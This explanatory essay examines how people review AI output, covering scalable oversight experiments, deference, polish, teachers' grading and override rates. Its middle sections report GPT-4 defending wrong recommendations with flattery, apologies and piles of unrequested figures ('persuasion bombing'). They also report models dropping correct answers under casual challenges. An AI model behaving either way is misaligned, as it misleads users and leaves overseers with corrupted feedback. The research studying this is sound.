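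Recchia and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in the original conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and the gap was larger in a second dataset. If questioning the model had led to right answers, one might expect more messages on the questions participants got right. But people also ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong, so the pattern doesn't prove that they simply deferred.

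Bowman's participants did some checking. They restarted conversations to cross-examine the model and told it when they spotted a mistake, after which it usually changed its answer. In their second task, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too long to read in that time. The "answer or defer" rule predicts a score of 72% on this task, and the pairs scored 76.8%. Checking may explain the difference, since participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. Bowman and colleagues did not think their simple method would be good enough for more capable systems.

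### Plain deference as the score to beat

A review procedure should therefore do better than a person who accepts everything. For questions with two possible answers, a reviewed answer is right with probability

r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

where r is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of its right answers that reviewers reject, and c is the catch rate. Accepting everything gives r. Review beats that only if

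c ÷ f > r ÷ (1 − r)

When an AI is 75% accurate, reviewers must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones in order to reject more wrong answers than right ones overall. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the ratio of the two rates was only about 2.1. When an AI is 95% accurate, the ratio has to exceed 19, so reviewers who still caught 37.5% of the errors could reject no more than about 2% of the right answers.

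The "answer or defer" rule gives a slightly higher baseline. By the same reasoning as for MMLU, participants in the first study knew about 10% of the answers. If they had relied on their own judgment only for those and deferred on the rest, they would have scored 77.5%.

Accuracy isn't the only reason to review, though, because a missed error may do far more harm than a false alarm, as in baggage screening. Rejections can also be useful even when many are mistaken. About 41% of the model's original answers that participants rejected were wrong, compared with 20% of those they accepted. Treating every rejection as a correction would teach the model many mistakes, but a developer could instead send the rejected answers to an expert, who would find errors about twice as often as among the accepted ones.

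In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Researchers have often compared it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is right only half the time. A judge who always agrees with that model scores 50%. Some of the best-known results in scalable oversight come from this comparison, which is easier than one with open consultancy. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would normally give, so a judge who always agrees scores as high as the model does. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which another method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. They did not test full debates themselves, so debate may still beat open consultancy.

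AI companies don't seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Ordinary human review also has gaps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, criticises claims of a "human in the loop" that don't specify what the person verifies or how anyone tracks that person's accuracy.

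### Following answers that people could have checked

People can accept wrong answers even when they know enough to check them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that need little knowledge but have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

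In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven such puzzles. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

| | Share of puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and giving right answers | 71.0% |
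| AI available and giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". When participants opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* rounds this to 80% but omits that the figure covers only people who chose to consult the AI. Participants consulted it on about half of the puzzles, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which the AI would have given one. Some would have made the same mistake alone, because the AI gave the answer that people tend to think of first. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

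Participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident. In another experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. People who rely on feeling unsure to decide when to check an answer would have had little reason to check.

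When people were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right, they overrode the AI on 42.3% of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong, up from 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. The experiment tested money and feedback together, so it can't separate their effects. Money made no measurable difference in Recchia and colleagues' first study, which suggests that feedback may explain much of the improvement. But giving that feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, and such a person may not be available when reviewers need help because a question is too hard for them.

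### Pairs that do worse than the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever did better alone. Working together tended to reduce performance when making decisions and improve it when creating content.

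Results also depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study. People who know a subject well can often tell when to rely on the AI, while those the AI outperforms are more likely to override it when it is right.

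The average loss from pairing people with AI may not be inevitable. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall loss or gain. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Shaw and Nave's results with feedback support this, but Bowman's participants also saw the right answer after every question, and their accuracy was on average only 0.7% higher in the second half of their work.

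In these experiments, Bowman and colleagues used a model from 2022, and Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so people who always accepted the model's answer would score higher, and it would be harder to do better by checking. Current models also do long tasks by themselves, which gives people much more to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result when they used a display that listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way. Other designs that drew attention to the steps gave participants useful context, but could also make them feel justified in relying on the agent too much.

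### When deferring is sensible

Deference can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave say surrender is "not inherently irrational", because following a statistically better system can be the best available choice. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study would have scored four points higher if they had always deferred. Even in Shaw and Nave's experiment, someone who followed every answer would have been right about half the time, slightly more often than people without AI. Participants also had no reason to suspect that the researchers had told the AI to give wrong answers.

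Accepting every answer can be sensible for each reviewer but leave the developer with no useful feedback. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who would be right 70% of the time working alone can be right 95% of the time by accepting every answer. The developer then receives 1,000 approvals, as many as a perfect system would get. An approval is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers are less likely to be approved, and this reviewer approves right and wrong answers alike.

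Suppose five people research each question without seeing the AI's answer, and each is right 70% of the time, slightly less often than the ten people who worked without AI in Recchia and colleagues' second study. If the five people's mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time.

| | Majority agrees with the AI | Majority disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (950) | 795 | 155 |
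| AI wrong (50) | 8 | 42 |

The AI is right in 155 of the 197 disagreements, so anyone who needs an answer immediately is still more likely to be right by siding with it. But an expert who examined only those 197 answers would find 42 of the 50 errors, whereas the deferring reviewer would report none. People can therefore follow the AI and still help correct it, provided someone records what they thought before they saw its answer.

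This is expensive. At 20 minutes per question, the five people would need almost 1,700 hours, so a company would probably do it only for a sample. Their mistakes would not be fully independent, because they might all find the same misleading web page. The method also needs people who know something about the subject or can find it out. If each were right only 55% of the time, like participants in the first study before they talked to the model, the majority would be right 59% of the time.

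Hiding the AI's answer may not keep people's judgements independent. Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators can often guess what a model would say. For example, an evaluator checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals already knows what it will claim, and may be inclined to believe it because it has been right about so much else.

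## Why people hesitate to contradict a fluent system

Many mistakes in AI output go unreported. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise her lease, and the summary gives a notice period of 30 days. The lease specifies 60, as she once knew, but she closes the window without comment. The chatbot's developer doesn't learn of the mistake, and the log looks the same as if the answer had been right.

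Someone who doesn't correct an AI system's inaccurate summary may feel that complaining would be rude, even to a machine. The summary may look so professional that they never compare it with what they remember. Or they may notice the difference and assume their own memory is at fault. One way to tell these reasons apart is to have another person ask them about the summary afterwards.

| Reason for silence | What she tells the other person | What should bring out an objection |
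|---|---|---|
| Politeness | The summary is wrong | Asking for her opinion outside the chat |
| Fluency taken as a sign of accuracy | The summary is fine | Making the summary look less finished, or marking it as unchecked |
| Doubt about her own competence | It may be wrong, but she isn't sure | A way to find out who is right, such as a link to the clause |

### Politeness towards a computer

People tend to give kinder opinions of someone when that person is the one asking. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask how she liked his book. Nass and his colleagues tested whether people extend the same courtesy to computers in an experiment first published in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney returned to the subject in 1999. Heyselaar (2023) describes and repeats the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. CASA stands for "Computers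 Are Social Actors", the theory that people unconsciously treat computers as they treat each other.

A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew. It then gave a 12-question test, told every student that eight answers were right, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Afterward, the students rated the sessions on 21 adjectives such as "competent", "helpful" and "fair". Some typed their ratings into the same computer, and others into an identical one in the next room.

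In the original study, students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who rated it on another computer gave it 4.5. The difference was about one and a half standard deviations, with about ten students in each group. The ratings given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

Heyselaar's 132 participants gave an average score of 5.7 on both computers. The published figures imply a 95% interval that rules out a politeness effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations. The ratings also varied equally in both groups.

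Heyselaar points out that people in her experiment may still have been polite, but to both computers, because they assumed the two were connected. Both of her averages are close to the score that students in the original study gave the computer when they rated it on that same computer, which fits this explanation. But different students 30 years later may just have liked the lesson more.

She prefers the explanation that politeness wears off once a technology is no longer new. Some earlier studies of other machines found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to the voice assistant Alexa, while others found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. When people do respond socially to a machine, they seem to do so less than with a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented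 as a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* also challenges the idea that people talk to people and computers in the same way, and participants in *One size fits all?* did not show robots the same consideration as they showed humans.

None of these studies settles the matter for modern chatbots. The computer in the original experiment called itself "this computer" and avoided language that suggested a self. Today's chatbots say "I", apologise and thank people for their patience, which could well bring back some of users' politeness towards them. But people now also have a lot of practice with talking machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that frequent users develop separate habits for machines and stop applying the ones they use with people.

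Politeness is currently the explanation with the weakest support, but researchers could easily test it by repeating the experiment with a chatbot. They would ask half the users to rate its answers in the chat and the other half to rate them on an unrelated website. The result would matter to developers because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons usually appear directly under the answer, and those ratings are too high if people are polite to chatbots.

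### Work that looks finished

People may also take good presentation as evidence that the content is right. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compares 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or program, with 8,621 in which it didn't, all from one week in January 2026. Anthropic checked each conversation for 11 user behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled use.

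| What the user did | Difference in conversations with an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Users who wanted a finished product gave more instructions but less criticism. This is all the more surprising because, across the whole sample, users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Refining was more common in conversations with an artifact, so one would expect questions about the reasoning to be about 9% more common there, but they were less common.

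Anthropic suggests that people see no need to question something that looks finished, but offers two other explanations. The tasks may differ, since designing a web page involves fewer facts to check than analysing a contract. Users may also test the work where Anthropic can't see it, for example by running a program on their own computer or showing a draft to a colleague. Some people check an answer against their own knowledge without typing anything.

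Users who test a program elsewhere are better protected than they appear from the logs, but Claude gets a correction only if they return and report what they found. Drops of three to five points may therefore overstate the decline in checking while still reflecting the decline in feedback fairly accurately.

The index has other gaps. It includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out everyone who accepted the first answer and left, who are probably the least critical users. A request for a change also doesn't necessarily fall under the three critical behaviours. "Make the heading blue" and "the total in the last row is wrong" could both count as refining the work, although only the second clearly points out an error.

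Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran an experiment that kept the task the same and varied only the presentation. It recruited 950 office workers and analysed the answers of 903. The workers reviewed a colleague's proposal for a self-help website that would reduce requests to the IT department. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits instead of IT requests.

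One group of reviewers read a rough draft, and another read a version that AI had polished by correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to mention one flaw in the draft and 15% less likely to mention another. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised.

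These are relative changes. For example, if 50% of reviewers had spotted the first flaw in the rough version, 39% would have spotted it in the polished one.

Atlassian describes polish as a signal to drop one's guard, but in its own data, reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly. They apparently worked harder and still found fewer flaws, so some of them may have missed flaws because business language is tiring to read. If so, a plainer style would help more than a warning.

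A third group read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. Of this group, 21% considered it highly finalised, compared with 37% of those who read the polished version without these additions. The share for the rough version must have been about 15%, since 37% is 2.5 times that. The third group was as willing to criticise the draft as readers of the rough version were. Atlassian says that the label almost entirely removes the effect of the polish, but its figures for the labelled draft cover willingness, finality and effort, not the share of reviewers who found each flaw. It also tested the label and the request together, so the request alone may have been enough.

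Reviewers' belief that it was too late to change anything seems to explain their reluctance better than sympathy for a hard-working colleague. Sympathy could explain some of it, since it is unpleasant to criticise someone's hard work, and reviewers were 1.7 times as likely to think that the author of the polished version had put in a lot of effort. But the label raised the share of reviewers who thought this from 64% to 69%, yet they became more willing to criticise.

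Chatbot answers nearly always look finished, even on the first attempt. Developers could add a similar label, but Atlassian's reviewers saw theirs once, while chatbot users would see it on every answer and might soon ignore it, as people do with approval prompts. A label that appeared only on answers the system rated as uncertain would be more informative, provided those ratings were accurate.

### Doubt about one's own competence

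Atlassian also found that employees under 30 and those in entry-level jobs mentioned far fewer flaws in the polished version. Managers and people over 45 did about equally well with both.

Junior employees may well have less confidence in their own judgement, which would fit the explanation that people keep quiet because they doubt themselves. A junior employee who wonders why the proposal measures website visits may conclude that experienced people do it that way. But managers also have more practice reviewing proposals, so they may have known what to look for. Atlassian counted a flaw only if the reviewer wrote about it, so its results don't distinguish people who missed the flaw from people who saw it and said nothing.

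The heart-sound study gives the clearest sign of self-doubt among the earlier cases. Participants who answered first seemed to doubt themselves before they doubted the failing AI, and few people reported that it had got worse. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, however, access to a chatbot made people more confident, so self-doubt is unlikely to explain why they followed its wrong answers.

The difference may come from whether people answered before seeing the AI's reply. A physician who has already given an answer and then sees the AI contradict it has to decide which of the two is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot before working out an answer has nothing to compare with the reply and no reason to feel doubt. If people had to answer first, they would notice more disagreements, but they might still stay silent because they assumed the mistake was their own.

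When the system is very accurate, self-doubt is also the most sensible of the three reasons, and telling people to trust themselves more would produce many mistaken objections. A developer could instead make it easy for people to object without claiming to be right. A button labelled "this doesn't match what I expected" would suit the tenant better than one labelled "wrong", and an expert could then decide which reports to follow up.

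### Replies that defend the original answer

People who do object may learn that objecting brings more argument. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues analysed conversations in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 generally defended it at greater length, even when it was wrong. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

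Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants. Stackpole (2026), writing for Harvard Business Review, reports 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, also gives 244 in *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* and reports 132 attempts to validate an answer.

These figures would fit together if 244 consultants took part and 72 of them challenged GPT-4, which would mean that about seven in ten never did. BCG's 2023 report on what appears to be the same experiment supports this. Consultants who used GPT-4 for business problem solving did 23% worse than those who worked without it. The logs contain some challenges, so BCG's statement that even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output is clearly too sweeping. Still, it suggests that challenges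 were uncommon.

The researchers sorted GPT-4's replies into the three classical kinds of persuasion:

- Ethos, an appeal to credibility. GPT-4 apologised for an error while treating it as minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the consultant for not having supplied the data.
- Logos, an appeal to reason. It added comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its first recommendation.
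- Pathos, an appeal to emotion. It praised the consultant's judgement, repeated the consultant's own wording, and wrote about what "we" could achieve.

In Walsh's account, GPT-4 responded to a consultant's first challenge with more statistics in support of its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. Further questions brought a mixture of these appeals, but the recommendation stayed the same. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions large volumes of unrequested data and analysis, and warns that they could lead people to override their own expert judgement.

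The classification alone can't show that GPT-4 did anything wrong. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which applies the same three categories to replies that challenge a model, defines logos to include logical argument, factual evidence and statistics. By that definition, persuasion includes a well-supported defence of a right answer, which is a reasonable response to a consultant who asks for a justification.

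Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, similarly says that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, and that he might defend his own approach against a professor in the same way. He also doubts that the business case had one correct answer, and notes that GPT-4 dates from 2023. BCG must have had some standard for a good answer to measure the 23% drop, but a sensible consultant might still have disagreed with that standard. His objection about the model's age is harder to answer, since later models may handle challenges quite differently.

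The accounts of the study also describe GPT-4's replies in much more detail than their effect. To test whether the extra material led consultants to drop justified objections, researchers would have to randomly assign consultants a long or a short defence and compare how many in each group did so.

### How a reply can discourage the next objection

Even a polite and well-organised defence takes time to read. Whether an objection is worth that time depends on how likely it is to succeed:

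expected minutes saved = s × k × V − C

Here s is the chance that the user's suspicion is right, k is the chance that objecting to a real error produces a correction, V is the time a correction saves, and C is the time needed to object and read the reply. Suppose a user is 40% sure there is a mistake, fixing it now would save 30 minutes later, and objecting and reading the reply would take three minutes.

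| Chance that a justified objection succeeds (k) | Minutes per objection (C) | Expected minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 9 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3 | −1.8 |
| 10% | 9 | −7.8 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a long defence discourages objections by making them less likely to succeed and by increasing the effort they take. Users who have had a few such replies could reasonably stop objecting even if they were right every time. They may also wrongly conclude that they were mistaken, because the long reply seems to have an answer for everything. The logs would look the same whether users stopped because objecting seemed futile or because they doubted themselves.

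Fact-checking the additional material takes even longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people talked with language models instructed to change their minds about a political issue. The models made 466,769 checkable claims, or about six per participant. At two minutes per claim, checking all six would take 12 minutes. The models in the BCG study had no such instructions, so ordinary replies may contain fewer claims, but a user who objects three times could easily end up with more to check than at the start.

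In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that some people treated manipulative chatbot replies as ordinary assistance. This is understandable, since a thorough answer is usually what a user wants.

Nobody seems to have followed the same users for long enough to see whether such replies make them object less. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests that people don't inevitably give up. But an interruption stops the agent at once and requires no argument. People may stop objecting if all they get is more text, even if they keep doing it where it visibly works.

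Randazzo and colleagues recommend that people check facts outside the chat, ask the model for neutral and academic replies, and use other AI systems to criticise its output. Checking elsewhere is good advice for a consultant whose client needs the right recommendation, but the correction often stays in the consultant's spreadsheet and never reaches GPT-4 or its developer. A company that gives its staff this advice should also give them a quick way to report errors outside the conversation, so that they don't have to win an argument with the model first.

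### Replies that give in

A model that always agrees with the user is no better. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models switched from their own answer to one a user proposed. They switched 56.1% of the time on average when the user gave full reasons, and 84.5% of the time when the user made a casual challenge called the "Sure Rebuttal".

The quality of the argument clearly wasn't what mattered most there, though reasons had some effect in other comparisons. GPT-4o-mini switched in 37.6% of cases when the user gave full reasons, 17.4% with shortened reasons, and 4.2% with only a different answer.

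GPT-4.1 switched to the challenger's answer 36.2% of the time when a user made the fully argued challenge in conversation, but chose that answer only 26.5% of the time when asked to judge between the two. An argument may therefore have more influence than it deserves when it comes from a user in conversation. However, GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, choosing the challenger's answer 37.6% of the time in conversation and 46.1% as a judge.

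A user who gets an apology and a new answer will probably feel that the objection worked. Whether it did depends on how much more often the model changes its answer when it is wrong than when it is right. The table compares three invented models for a user who challenges an answer they think has a 50% chance of being wrong.

| Model | Gives in when wrong | Gives in when right | Chance the answer was wrong if the model gives in | Chance it was wrong if the model defends it |
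|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Yielding | 85% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Responsive | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

A user can't learn whether an answer is right by challenging a model that always defends its answers or one that always abandons them, because the model responds the same way in either case. The reply is useful evidence only if the model changes its answer much more often when the user has found a real mistake, even if it rarely changes its answer overall.

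The two useless models damage the feedback developers receive in different ways. The stubborn model leaves a record of unresolved complaints, which a developer can at least investigate. The yielding model's logs are full of apologies, apparent corrections and satisfied users. Some of those corrections will have replaced a right answer with a wrong one without the user or the model detecting it. A developer who treated every apology as proof of an error would collect false corrections along with real ones.

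Tests of how models respond to criticism therefore need both correct and incorrect objections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) uses both corrective and misleading challenges over several turns. The stubborn model would get a nearly perfect score if all the challenges were misleading, while using only corrective ones would favour the yielding model over the responsive one.

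## Teachers and officials who sign off on AI decisions

Teachers and officials can overrule an AI system, whereas chatbot users can only object and hope the model changes its answer. A teacher can replace a suggested grade, and a caseworker can refuse to sign a recommendation. Laws on automated decisions rely heavily on this power, but it protects people only if teachers and officials use it when the system is wrong. They may instead rubber-stamp its decisions, approving them formally without any scrutiny that could have led to a refusal.

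### A wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one exercise, usually in their own subject, with an existing grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

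They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 in either version. The last column of the table compares the average gap with those three points.

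| Version | Supposed source of the 5 | Average gap | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). That is 22% of the 1.38-point gap when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade, and most accounts of the study use this percentage. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. By both estimates, the label lowered the student's grade by less than a third of a point out of ten.

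*Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) wrongly reports that teachers corrected the AI more than they corrected the colleague. They corrected the AI less, since a larger gap means that the grade stayed further from the fair one.

The 22% also isn't a difference in catch rates, because different catch rates can produce the same average gap. Suppose all the grades in the harsh version were between 5 and 8. With the AI label, the average gap could mean that 47% of teachers raised the grade to 8 and everyone else left it at 5, which would be a catch rate of 47%. It could also mean that every teacher noticed the error and raised the grade to about 6.4, which would be a catch rate of 100%.

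### How much of this is about AI

Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with the AI label. Teachers' final grades were almost 1.4 points from the fair grade even when the suggested 5 came from a colleague, although they only had to count the correct answers. The existing grade probably influenced them regardless of who had given it. Some teachers may also have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve an 8. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group graded the work without seeing a suggestion.

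In the lenient version, the AI label made no reliable difference. After adjustment, the gap was 0.11 points smaller with the AI label (95% interval from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 points larger). That range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two versions when they analyse them together, but the lenient result alone doesn't prove that teachers treat lenient grades from AI and from colleagues alike.

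Teachers removed less of the error from lenient grades than from harsh ones, whichever label they saw. Silicon Canals, in a close reading of the study, suggests that teachers tend to push grades up, which would bring them closer to an 8 and further from a 2.

The label had the largest effect on teachers who might seem best equipped to question an AI. In the harsh version, it widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. It had no reliable effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, or those who rated their technological literacy lower. But the intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the groups may not differ.

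Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The published estimates support a narrower claim about which groups' grades depended most on the label, because they compare teachers in the same group who saw different labels. A group can be sensitive to the label and still correct more of the error than other groups.

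### Teachers who distrusted the AI and followed it

In the survey, teachers on average rated the AI below the colleague as a source of grades. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," Megalokonomou said in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

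The researchers think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap because the researchers calculated each one separately. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The paper links the AI label to higher perceived ability in the harsh version, but elsewhere reports that teachers in both versions thought the colleague was more able. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing a grade, so, as Silicon Canals points out, someone who had just accepted the 5 had a reason to rate its source well.

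The stakes in the experiment were low because the student was fictional. The typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes. Real grading takes longer and matters more, but teachers also do it when they are tired, with dozens of papers and no list of which answers are correct.

Partial corrections like these also give misleading feedback. An AI trained on the teachers' grades would learn to give about 6.4 to work that deserves an 8. Its grading would be more accurate than before but still too harsh, and the teachers' signatures would suggest that the new grade was correct.

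Goulas and colleagues have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025). It compares teachers who get no suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a short explanation, and some suggestions are wrong. The comparison should show how much the suggestion itself changes teachers' grades, and whether an explanation helps them reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. The registry entry gives no results.

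### What an override rate can show

Public agencies rarely know the fair answer, so they can't calculate a gap like the one in the grading study. They usually know only how often staff change what the system recommended. This override rate mixes useful corrections with mistaken ones:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct outputs that officials change. Three very different offices can all have an override rate of 2%. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 decisions in each.

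| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Right outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful staff | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, deferential staff | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 |
| Mediocre system, misguided staff | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The first office catches every error, the second catches a tenth of them, and the third catches none. Someone who saw only the override rate could not tell the offices apart, so a low rate does not prove rubber-stamping.

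A low override rate is hard to interpret without knowing the error rate, as an example from Poland shows. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, examined the system in a 2015 report. Clerks could have caught more than half of the mistakes if one profile in a hundred was wrong, but at most 6% of them if one in ten was.

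The catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, so an agency can calculate this ceiling without knowing why its staff agreed with the system in each case. It can have other officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output, estimate the error rate from their decisions, and divide the override rate by that estimate. The agency could measure the catch rate more directly by planting errors.

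Given what is known about their working conditions, the Polish clerks probably did not review every profile carefully. Reported reasons for their low override rate include lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. These reports, rather than the override rate itself, are good grounds for suspecting that reviews were careless. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

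Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates risks such as a prisoner reoffending or becoming violent. In 2021 the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that officials disagreed with it in about 3% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because staff themselves assess the prisoner on dozens of factors and enter the answers. Their judgement already shapes the score, and they may agree with it because it reflects their own answers. If they dislike the likely result, they could also change an answer instead of overriding the score. This may help the prisoner, but it would look like agreement in the records.

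It is also unclear what counts as an error in a risk score. If a prisoner given a 20% risk of reoffending does reoffend, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong. Showing that would require comparing estimates with outcomes across many prisoners, which officials who see one prisoner at a time can't do.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell which is which.

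Green also argues that such policies do harm even when the overseer changes nothing. A government can answer objections to an unreliable or unfair system by pointing to the official who has the final say, so requiring oversight makes the system easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of preventing it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would be able to examine both before the agency adopts the system.

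Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, shares much of this criticism. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater" when agencies introduce AI to save time and then expect officials to scrutinise it. In his experiments, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. But he draws a more hopeful conclusion than Green. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use, check whether the workload leaves time for scrutiny, and make sure officials can in practice use their right to override.

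The main reply to Green is that an official with enough time, independent information, real authority and protection from blame may review decisions properly, so the failure of badly designed oversight doesn't show that all oversight fails. The software company described earlier, where the review load doubled, shows what happens when reviewers don't have enough time.

If an official releases a prisoner despite a high risk score and the prisoner commits a serious crime, the official will have to explain why they ignored the warning. If they keep the prisoner inside, nobody will find out whether the prisoner would have stayed out of trouble. Following a harsh score is therefore safer for the official, even when they think it is probably wrong. Authority to override the score doesn't change this unless the agency also protects officials from blame when they had good reasons but turned out to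 be wrong.

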